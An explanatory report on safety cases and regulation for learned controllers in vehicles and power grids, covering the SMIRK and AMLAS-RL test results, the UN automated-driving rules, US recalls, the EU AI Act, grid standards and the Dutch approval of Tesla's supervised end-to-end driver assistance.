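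**Verification.** People independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both. Anyone who uses a proof must also explain why the proved property expresses the requirement. For SMIRK, engineers from another company led the verification.

**Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the complete system and test it in realistic scenarios. They list its likely errors so that other components can compensate for them, and they monitor whether assumptions such as good lighting still hold. They must repeat this stage for every update.

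### Test results for SMIRK

The independent team tested the network on about 209,000 images:

| Measure | Limit | Camera network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

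The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row shows that the test was looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, while the test accepted 97%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK passed the test without meeting the requirement.

The anomaly detector also increased SMIRK's pedestrian misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. In the paper's results by group, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses involved the construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The training data contained no construction workers, so the detector may have treated this figure as an anomaly. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one such error can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

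Borg and colleagues then tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking in all 25, which was the criterion for passing, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. The car and pedestrian would have taken about a second to meet, long enough for full braking to slow the car much more, so an assessor should ask when the brakes began to act. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with other objects.

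The paper reports many of its limits. The simulated scenes varied little apart from moving clouds. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all other objects shared a simpler one, so more realistic radar might have changed the results. The anomaly detector was unreliable within 10 metres, and the team switched it off at that range. SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the image.

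The companies involved were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team therefore removed most of the information about who contributed what, and warned against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. For a commercial product, an assessor would need to know who made and approved each decision.

### What AMLAS-RL changes

AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn from fixed, labelled data. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, so Imrie and colleagues replace AMLAS's three datasets with three plans. The training plan describes the simulator, how each run starts and ends, and what the developers record. The internal test plan sets out how they will evaluate the result. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see during development.

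The safety argument needs separate evidence that the simulator reproduces the real system's dynamics, covers the operating domain and provides inputs like those of the real sensors. The training plan must also expose the controller to important situations often enough.

At the requirements stage, engineers mark safety requirements that conflict with the controller's goal, because training may sacrifice one for the other. They also record the reward function. The error log must contain sequences of actions instead of single wrong outputs.

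The worked example is a small simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It has to reach a goal within 250 time steps, before its energy runs out, in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that might damage its load. The training reward increases as the vehicle approaches the goal, and decreases by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision.

The developers ran 1,000 tests. The independent team then ran 500 with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 further runs to build a simplified probabilistic model, and calculated the same quantities from that:

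| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Independent random tests | Starts near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage to revise all three plans. The example ends there, with no retrained controller and no deployment.

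The other results do not show that the vehicle meets the first two requirements. The second requirement limits the time on each mission, but the test results give only averages. If the vehicle spent no time in unsafe zones on half the missions and 31 steps there on the other half, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would break the limit. The success rate is too close to 60% to show that the vehicle meets the first requirement. With 304 successes in 500 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 65%. The 57.6% success rate near the obstacle could also be below 60% by chance, but the developer has to show that the vehicle meets the requirement.

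The formal specification also swaps the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so one of the published formulas, as written, requires a collision probability of at least 0.6. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results match the intended meaning, but an assessor would still have to check which formula the team gave to the software.

These limits are far too loose for a road. A car that just met the collision limit and made two trips a day would hit something every five days on average. At ten miles per trip, that is 10,000 collisions per million miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison was 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. Many of the 10,000 collisions would injure nobody, but the gap would still be very large. The tests are also far too small for a real product. By the 3/T rule, showing that at most one mission in a million ends in a collision would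 take about three million collision-free missions.

Imrie and colleagues also cite a safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on a physical research vehicle, the Quanser QCar. The component's developers applied three of the AMLAS stages after building it.

The same method could structure a safety case for a learned grid controller, such as Wang and colleagues' vehicle-to-grid controller. The verification team could start some runs with the voltage near its limit and most batteries almost empty. The requirements should limit the longest time outside the voltage range as well as the average.

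### Criticisms and replies

Critics say safety cases invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them usually want to show that the product is safe and may look harder for support than for problems. AMLAS tries to counter this by having a separate team try to make the model fail, using data hidden from the developers. This worked in the AMLAS-RL example, where the independent team found a weakness that the developers' random tests had missed. It worked less well for SMIRK, because the independent team applied the same lenient 3% limit as the developers. Reviewers therefore need to compare the pass criteria with the original requirements before they look at the results.

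Another criticism is that a complete, well-organised case can create false confidence. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents and other items, and a reader may take their number as a sign of safety. But the method assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for this to the wider safety case. If those requirements are too weak, the component can meet them all and still be dangerous. Borg and colleagues cite research that describes how to decide whether a safety case adequately addresses a concern as an open question.

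Developers make assumptions about a learned component whether or not they write a safety case. A written case at least gives others something specific to challenge. That is a good reason to require one, but not to treat it as proof of safety.

The most serious criticism is that outside assessors may be unable to test the argument. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts in the development team assess its technical substance. An assessor could therefore confirm that every claim has a supporting document without discovering that the document is wrong. The developer also does not have to publish technical details, and the assessment report does not reveal the contents of the case.

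This arrangement has advantages. The developers usually know the system best, an audit can still expose missing evidence, and confidentiality protects trade secrets. But outsiders can find SMIRK's 1% and 3% limits because its requirements, test criteria and results are public. A manufacturer could allow similar scrutiny without publishing everything if it gave an independent technical team the raw results and the means to repeat selected tests. Where the law requires a manufacturer to submit a safety case, the authority could make this access a condition of approval.

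## Which laws apply to learned control in vehicles and power systems

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules that require a safety case for self-driving vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a partly different group that includes the United States and China. Power systems have no equivalent rules. Utilities and reliability regulators can set requirements for how equipment behaves, but they rarely ask whether engineers wrote the control rule or trained it.

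### Two UN instruments for automated driving

The two instruments have largely the same technical content but belong to different treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals. A 1998 agreement does not provide for this recognition, and Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the regulations made under it as non-binding templates. Both instruments cover systems that perform the whole driving task (Level 3 and above). Driver assistance that needs constant supervision has separate rules, including UN Regulation No. 171.

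More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all for the new regulation, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to the 1998 agreement.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take effect about one month after the vote, but the treaty notice is more authoritative.

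According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes vehicle regulations, the adopted text is UN document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137 with the changes in WP.29-199-07. The proposal for the GTR is ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139.

A GTR has no legal force until a country puts it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party should start a national process to adopt all or part of the text, and must notify the forum in writing if it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text as federal regulation.

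China has moved faster. In January 2026 its representative described national rules that were based on the draft GTR but more detailed. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

| Rules | Who decides before sale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A type-approval authority | Due to enter into force at the end of January 2027 |
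| GTR No. 26 | Depends on the country that adopts it | Established, but not binding by itself |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | The Chinese authorities | Starts on 1 July 2027 for new types |
| US federal rules | The manufacturer | No federal standard for automated driving |

Regulation 2018/858 brings UN Regulations into the European Union's type-approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). The EU has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

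### What the manufacturer must supply

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers development, production and use on the road. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. For a learned driving system, an auditor could ask who approves the training data, who may release new weights, and what happens when a test result is worse than expected.

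The manufacturer must also test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It has to show that its simulator is credible and explain the simulator's limits. The authority judges whether the test environments are suitable and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

The test results support the safety case, which has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its operating domain. According to Sidley's account of the January draft, the manufacturer describes this domain by geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The rules also distinguish systems that rely on a person to take over from systems that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that if a person who should take over does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

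After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. Crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so a European Commission paper from October 2026 tested measures of risky driving on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the results, the best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead. By that measure, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883, where guessing would score 0.5). Most alarms would still be false, because normal driving is far more common than crashes.

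Finally, the vehicle must record safety-relevant data, protect it from manipulation and make it available in a standard format. A May 2026 proposal to amend the GTR text specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). To reproduce a decision made by an end-to-end driving network, investigators may also need the exact weights, the inputs from the other sensors and any internal memory the network had built up before the recording began.

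### Judgement instead of a pass mark

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the record of that meeting. Many performance requirements are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft.

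The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A British proposal for the guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the manufacturer explain how it applies this benchmark. The manufacturer could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or define careful behaviour directly.

The choice of reference driver can decide whether an automated car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and any driver can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops within 43.6 metres. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 58.6 metres and hits the pedestrian at 11.0 metres per second (39 km/h). An automated car that needs 55 metres to stop hits the pedestrian at 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h). It does worse than the first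 driver and better than the second, so a manufacturer could pass or fail the same car by changing the reference driver's assumed reaction time.

The benchmark is also stricter than the one in Waymo's crash comparison, which uses actual human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A car can crash less often than that population and still drive less well than a careful person in some situations.

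Fixed tests have their own weakness, because a manufacturer can train a network on the published scenarios until it passes. A safety case requires the manufacturer to argue that the system is safe across its whole operating domain, but it leaves more to the approval authority's judgment. Differences between authorities matter because of mutual recognition. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that only receive approvals from abroad. The British representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If one authority accepts a weak safety case, the other countries that apply the regulation may therefore have to accept the vehicles it covers.

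### What the guidance document can settle

To reduce such differences, the UN working groups have drafted a guidance and interpretation document for both instruments. It explains the terms and gives examples of suitable evidence without adding obligations. It covers how to define the operating domain, structure a safety case, judge a simulator's credibility and carry out an authority's confirmatory tests. It also has templates for reports on vehicles in use, with thresholds for the events that manufacturers must report.

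At a meeting in July 2026, the drafters worked through nearly 60 requests for changes. The forum may adopt the guidance document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That would be about two months after Regulation No. 185 enters into force, so the first authorities to receive applications may have to work from a draft.

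Guidance cannot change the text of Regulation No. 185. In September 2026 Britain listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that have no matching requirement. A second drafting phase will consider such problems. Its working group was due to first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver its proposals by January 2029.

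End-to-end driving is on that group's agenda. Japan has proposed that the group first identify the problems, then consider special requirements, and only then amend the text. The Japanese paper mentions that it is hard to see how an end-to-end network makes decisions, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the cause of a crash. The group's mandate also requires its proposals to be technology neutral. The group could address end-to-end driving and stay technology neutral by requiring every manufacturer to be able to reproduce a recorded decision, which would be easy for some designs and hard for others.

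The treatment of retraining is also unsettled. According to a UN document on AI in vehicles, retraining creates a new version, which needs new verification, validation and assessment and a controlled update under Regulation No. 156. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover training data, model development and changes, and remove the need to reapprove model updates. Manufacturers could then correct faults sooner, but auditing their procedures would not replace comparing the old and new networks case by case.

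### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but no federal standard covers automated driving as a whole. A robotaxi company therefore certifies features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and does not need federal approval for its driving software before the first trip. States can add conditions, such as the permits California requires for driverless vehicles.

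A safety case would be hard to turn into a federal standard, because federal law requires such standards to be objective. NHTSA's 2024 standard on automatic emergency braking takes the usual form, specifying track tests in which the car must avoid touching the vehicle or pedestrian ahead. A laboratory can repeat such a test and get a clear answer, but experts may disagree about whether a risk is unreasonable.

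NHTSA's main power over learned driving systems applies after vehicles are sold, when it can investigate a possible defect, ask for data and, if necessary, order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and provide a free remedy. A defect qualifies if it creates an unreasonable risk, even if it violates no safety standard.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a human had to supervise. According to Tesla's defect report, the software could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, or enter one with a stop sign without stopping completely. NHTSA had asked for the recall. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to correct the behaviour with an over-the-air update. The system used neural networks to interpret camera images but still relied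 partly on hand-written code to plan the car's path, so it was not yet an end-to-end network.

The recall defined the defect as driving behaviour rather than a faulty part. This suits learned systems, because the law can apply without anyone identifying the weights responsible. The weakness is that NHTSA does not approve an update before its release, though it can later investigate whether the update worked. In April 2024 it opened such an investigation into another Tesla recall, which concerned how well the cars kept drivers attentive.

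The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. On 31 July 2026 it published a notice asking for comments on possible topics by 31 July 2027, a deadline it may extend. It plans to release drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. The proposed chapters include safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance, advanced testing methods and monitoring after deployment, so they overlap considerably with the GTR. Manufacturers are not legally required to follow the guidance, and following it would not give them federal approval.

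The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats vehicles and power systems differently. It lists AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and show adequate accuracy and robustness. The provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, which is closer to American self-certification of vehicles than to European type approval.

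The AI Act also covers cars, but most of its high-risk obligations do not apply to them directly. EU lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under the vehicle type-approval laws. A manufacturer of a learned braking system therefore seeks approval from the vehicle approval authority and does not need a separate AI Act assessment for the braking function.

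A 2026 amendment, often called the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk obligations. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of them would have applied. National Law Review reports the new date for critical infrastructure, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date for AI in certain other products:

| AI system | Original date | New date |
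|---|---|---|
| Safety component in electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in road vehicles | Through vehicle type-approval law | Through vehicle type-approval law |

Vehicle law is in Section B of the same annex, so the 2028 date does not make the high-risk obligations apply to a car's driving network.

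For grid equipment, it is difficult to decide what counts as a safety component. A recital in the Act's 2024 text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A trained detector that disconnects an overheating grid battery fits this description well. A network that follows a volt-var curve fits it less well, because regulating voltage is part of normal operation. A learned supervisor that controls the voltage of a whole district is harder to classify, since its purpose is normal control but its failure could damage equipment. Its provider would be wise to document the reasons for the classification and not to assume that control systems always fall outside the rule.

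Under a transitional rule, the Act applies to systems already on the market before the application date only after a significant change in their design. For a learned grid controller, it therefore matters whether retraining counts as such a change. A lawyer may regard new weights in the same network, trained for the same purpose, as a small change, but an engineer would not.

### Who can require what on the grid

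In the United States, responsibility depends mainly on where the equipment connects and how large it is:

| Who sets the requirement | Who must comply | What it can mean for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, under state or local rules | Owner of a home or business system | Certified equipment, specified settings and permission to connect |
| Transmission provider, under FERC's connection rules | Developer or owner of a large plant | Studies, models and information about planned modifications |
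| NERC, with FERC's approval | Registered plant owners and grid operators | Ride-through, verified models, controlled software changes and qualified operators |

The utility has the most direct influence on a small inverter because it can refuse to connect it, or later disconnect an installation that disturbs the network. Unlike a vehicle authority, the utility does not approve the design for the whole country.

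Plants on the transmission system also have obligations under their connection agreements that continue after construction. FERC's standard agreement for large plants requires an owner to tell the transmission provider about modifications that could affect the provider's network. An owner who retrains a plant's voltage controller should expect to notify the provider, even if the hardware stays the same. In the European Union, a 2016 network code on generators sets comparable connection requirements, and the network operator checks that new plants meet them.

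NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States they become mandatory when FERC approves them, and a serious violation can cost more than a million dollars a day. NERC registers the companies that own or operate important equipment and holds them responsible for how it performs, but it does not certify controllers. The ride-through standard that FERC approved in 2025 works this way. Since 2026, registration has also covered solar, wind and battery plants with a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes that connect at 60 kilovolts or more.

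NERC standard MOD-026 requires owners of large plants to compare their model of the voltage controls with measurements. If a change alters the plant's response, the owner has to update the model. Planners use these models to simulate faults across whole regions. Standard model libraries describe conventional controllers with a few gains and limits, so they may not reproduce a neural network's response. The owner might have to supply the frozen network as part of the model, and again after each retraining.

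Thousands of small devices can each fall below these thresholds even when one program controls them all. A company that manages 10,000 home inverters of 10 kilowatts each controls 100 megawatts, five times the size at which a solar plant may need to register. But NERC's standards generally do not apply to the company, because each inverter connects to a distribution network. Only each utility's connection rules apply to the inverters, even though a fault in the company's learned supervisor could affect the transmission system as much as a fault in a large plant.

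### Machine learning in grid control rooms

NERC's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations* treats machine learning mainly as support for human operators, for example in forecasting and in recognising unusual conditions. It discusses risks such as poor data, outputs that operators cannot explain and too much trust in the tool. The white paper is advice, so a grid operator does not violate a reliability standard merely by departing from it.

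NERC's binding standards lead to a similar division of work. They require grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with NERC-certified people, and make each operator responsible for keeping its part of the grid reliable. A trained model that recommends moving 200 megawatts from one generator to another fits easily within these rules, because a certified person can accept or reject the advice.

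Automatic control is not forbidden either. Conventional software already adjusts generators every few seconds to balance supply and demand, too often for a person to approve each command. A learned controller could do the same job behind a conventional safety layer.

NERC's cybersecurity standards also cover updates to the more important control systems. Companies must record the installed software, authorise changes and check that the changes do not weaken security controls. For a learned controller, the record should include the weights file. These checks can detect tampering, but they do not test whether new weights keep the grid stable.

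## The Dutch approval of Tesla's end-to-end driver assistance

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that can steer, brake and accelerate on motorways and in cities while a driver supervises. Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) reported that this was the first approval of the technology in Europe. Tesla called the system Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised. In October the company changed its European name to Tesla Assisted Driving, after years of criticism that it had marketed the system as fully self-driving, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026). Before any Dutch customer could use the system, RDW had to judge a learned controller that does most of the driving.

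### One network and a responsible driver

RDW specialists Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) described the technology to other European authorities in June. Their *ADAS L2 developments* contrasts conventional assistance systems, which have separate blocks for sensing, planning and acting, with end-to-end systems, which use a single large network. Tesla's version relies mainly on eight cameras that cover all directions. The network learns to imitate safe human driving, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence file for the exemption.

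The driver stays responsible at all times. RDW says drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are available. If the driver is inattentive, the system gives warnings and eventually becomes temporarily unavailable. If the driver does not respond at all, the car slows to a stop. Because the driver stays responsible, this is a Level 2 system, which falls under UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance and not under No. 185 on self-driving vehicles. The driver fills the role that a safety layer has in other designs, and Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, calls monitoring and intervention by the driver the system's primary means of managing risk.

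### Why the system did not fit UN Regulation No. 171

Gouweleeuw and Mostert give two reasons why an end-to-end system may not meet all the requirements of Regulation No. 171. Developers sometimes cannot practically hold such a system to specific limits, and traditional tests suit it poorly because they depend on repeatable runs.

Sideways acceleration in bends is an example of the first problem. Tesla's file uses a threshold of 3 metres per second squared. A conventional planner can calculate the highest speed that stays within this threshold, which in a roundabout with a radius of 20 metres is √(3 × 20), or 7.7 metres per second (28 km/h). An end-to-end network has no separate planning step where engineers could put this calculation. They could add a limiter after the network, but if it reduced the steering in mid-bend, the car would run wide. Tesla instead argued that its system reaches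 the threshold 55% to 75% less often than people driving Teslas do. That result is useful, but a rule that sets a limit normally requires the system never to exceed it.

Tests are hard to repeat because the network responds to the whole camera image. Light and background differ between runs on the same track, and the car may behave differently in each, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it would be for a controller that follows written rules.

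Tesla asked for five exemptions from the regulation. It wanted the system to be able to start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking for hands on the wheel, both on motorways and on other roads, even if the driver had just received an attention warning. It also asked to exceed the limits on sideways acceleration and, in some cases, the detected speed limit. Only part of this follows from using a single network. A system with hand-written planning could also change lanes unprompted or keep up with speeding traffic, and the regulation restricts these features for every design.

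### The exemption in Article 39

The EU's Regulation 2018/858 has a procedure for technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. Under Article 39, an approval authority must grant the approval if the application meets three conditions:

- It states why the technology is incompatible with the rules.
- It describes the effects on safety and the environment, and the measures that ensure at least the same level of protection as the rules in question.
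- It contains test descriptions and results that prove this equivalence.

The approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states may recognise it, but it becomes valid across the EU only if the European Commission authorises it after a vote by the member states. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on motorways.

The safety of FSD Supervised must be compared with the safety that the waived rules would provide. For hands-off driving, the closest baseline would be a Tesla with an approved assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. Most of Tesla's studies use manually driven Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking as the baseline. RDW compared test vehicles with recent Teslas that lacked FSD Supervised and complied with European rules, but it has not said whether the drivers of those recent Teslas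 were using another assistance system.

### RDW's assessment and its evidence

According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, the authority compares the technology with the current regulation, defines the exemptions the technology needs, and assesses the manufacturer's data, studies and test reports. It then checks this evidence by verifying the simulation tools and testing on a track and on public roads. It also audits the manufacturer's safety management system and reviews the safety concept again before deciding.

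RDW published the main quantities after questions in the Dutch parliament, in RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*:

| Part of the assessment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total duration | More than 18 months |
| RDW's own tests, on tracks and public roads | More than 1,000 runs over more than 3,000 hours |
| Driving with the system in Europe | 1.8 million km |
| Reporting after approval | Monthly for now, instead of yearly |

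A thousand runs can expose recurring errors and show whether the driver monitoring works, but they cannot establish a crash rate. Even if all had succeeded, the 3/T rule from the section on testing would only put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per run. The 1.8 million km are also too few, because even with no collisions they would only put an upper bound of one per 600,000 km on the collision rate. Tesla reports that manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one major collision, such as one that triggers an airbag, every 5.65 million km in Europe in 2025.

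Any claim of equal crash safety therefore needs events that are more common than crashes, or data from elsewhere. Tesla's file contains both. In Europe, automatic emergency braking intervened 77% to 97% less often with the system than in manual driving. But the European cars with the system had Tesla's own test drivers, and customers may supervise it less carefully. The collision rates with the system come from North America:

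| Major collisions per million miles, 2025 | With the system, North America | Manual, North America | Manual, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Main through roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Busier urban roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local streets | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

The system looks much safer than North American drivers on every type of road, but shows no significant difference in safety from European drivers on motorways or local streets. Neither comparison isolates the system's effect, because drivers choose when to switch it on and Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

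Tesla also tested the system on fixed routes in six European cities, which it chose for their difficulty. Over 611 drives, it scored about 233,000 encounters with features such as crossings and roundabouts, and it reported no safety-critical events. An encounter counted as a failure if the safety driver had to intervene, which happened at one traffic light in 40 and one stop sign in 14. The failures totaled 2,267, nearly four per drive, although a single intervention may have counted more than once. These results support using the system only with an alert driver.

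In June a Reuters investigation alleged that Tesla had given European authorities misleading safety statistics. The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that one could question Tesla's statistics but that they were not the basis of the approval, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reported that RDW denied the data were misleading. RDW says its specialists checked how Tesla collected the data and reviewed the statistical analysis. These checks are a substantial safeguard, but RDW's own runs were too few to compare crash rates, so any conclusion about crashes has to depend heavily on data that Tesla collected.

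### 24 million kilometres without a "relevant" incident

In June RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". By the 3/T rule, this puts the rate of such incidents at no more than one per 8 million km, with 95% confidence.

| Measure | Average distance per event |
|---|---|
| Relevant incident, worst rate compatible with the Dutch record | 8 million km |
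| Major collision, manually driven Teslas in Europe | 5.65 million km |
| Road death, at the American rate in RAND's calculation | 148 million km |

The record is about 18 times too short to support a claim about deaths. RAND calculated that such a claim needs 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death, which would take more than three years at the pace of those first ten weeks. The record on major collisions is more encouraging. At 8 million km per major collision, it is better than the rate for manual driving, but only if every major collision counts as relevant and the system was on for at least 17 of the 24 million km.

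RDW has confirmed neither. It describes the cars as "equipped with" the system, so the reported distance could include driving by hand. The average of 600 km per car in ten weeks is low for ordinary driving. The figure may cover only driving with the system on, or some owners may have received the system late. RDW has also not published a definition of "relevant". The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group in Brussels, reports that Dutch drivers have filmed cars with the system crossing solid lane lines (ETSC, 2026). A definition limited to crashes would exclude these cases.

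EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026) points out that such mileage measures the driver and the software together. That is the right thing to measure when approving a supervised system, but nobody outside RDW and Tesla knows how often Dutch drivers had to correct the network.

In late November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that RDW had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April. This is weaker than the June statement, because an incident can occur without an intervention. RDW could settle most of these doubts by publishing its definition, the distance driven with the system on, and the number of major collisions.

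### The safety council's objections

ETSC sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asks for public evidence that the system improves safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology already compulsory in the EU. It cites American research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. RDW replied in its June explanation that it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. RDW also changed its description of the system from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe as" them in June. The June wording is closer to what Article 39 requires and easier to defend.

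ETSC also asked how the system determines whether a driver's hands are available, what it does if the driver is holding a phone, and how hands-off driving affects reaction times. In a June letter to transport ministers, ETSC argued that drivers become less attentive as a system appears more capable. The US National Transportation Safety Board had linked such overreliance to two fatal crashes. RDW says the monitoring is continuous and strict, but it has published no error rates or reaction times.

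According to Tesla's file, a monitoring warning preceded only 2.5% of the 513 million lane changes the system made in North America. But this figure covers only the inattention that the monitor detected, and Tesla collected the data with the North American version of the monitor. Traficom also raised the problem that, to take over, drivers must first move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning. If this takes half a second at 100 km/h, the car travels another 14 metres.

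ETSC also listed two American investigations, one into cars running red lights and the other into a failure to warn drivers when camera visibility is poor. RDW says that the American and European software versions are not comparable. If so, the investigations are less relevant to Europe, but so are the North American collision rates in Tesla's file, which it uses as evidence of safety.

Finally, ETSC asks who would investigate a serious crash, since Europe has no independent body like the American safety board. According to ETSC (2026), RDW said at a meeting on 1 July that if something happened in another country that had recognised the approval, it would contact that country's authorities to discuss it. This does not settle who would lead a technical investigation or publish its findings.

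### The speed margin

The most specific dispute, described in Claims Journal (2026), concerned two speed functions. "Contextual Max Speed" adapts the car's speed to surrounding traffic. "Speed Offset" let the driver set a margin of up to 50% above the limit. According to Traficom, the justification was that the system sometimes misreads a limit and could otherwise drive too slowly. Estonia accepted the system despite concerns about speeding, reasoning that the driver is responsible. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject both functions.

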